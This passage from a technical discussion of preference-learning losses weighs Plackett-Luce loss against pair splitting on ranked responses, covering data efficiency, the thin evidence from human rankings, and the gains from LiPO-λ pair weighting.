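These results don't rule out the small advantage the theory predicts. If labelers followed PL and the responses were nearly equal, pair splitting would need about 4% more rankings than the PL loss with three responses and 13% more with eight. A 13% difference in data could easily change a policy's win rate by less than the one-point margins in Liu and colleagues' tests.

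The evidence is weakest for human rankings, which the theory was meant to describe. Nearly all the language-model results come from lists sorted by a reward model, and the one test on human rankings had 155 prompts. A better test would use thousands of human rankings of four or more responses and train several policies with each loss to separate the effect of the loss from variation between runs.

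For a developer who already has the rankings, other choices mattered more in these experiments than the choice between the two losses. Both losses gave better results with more responses per prompt. Weighting the pairs, as LiPO-λ does, gained up to three points over pair splitting. The policy that was probably trained on ungrouped pairs did worse than one trained on a single pair per prompt.
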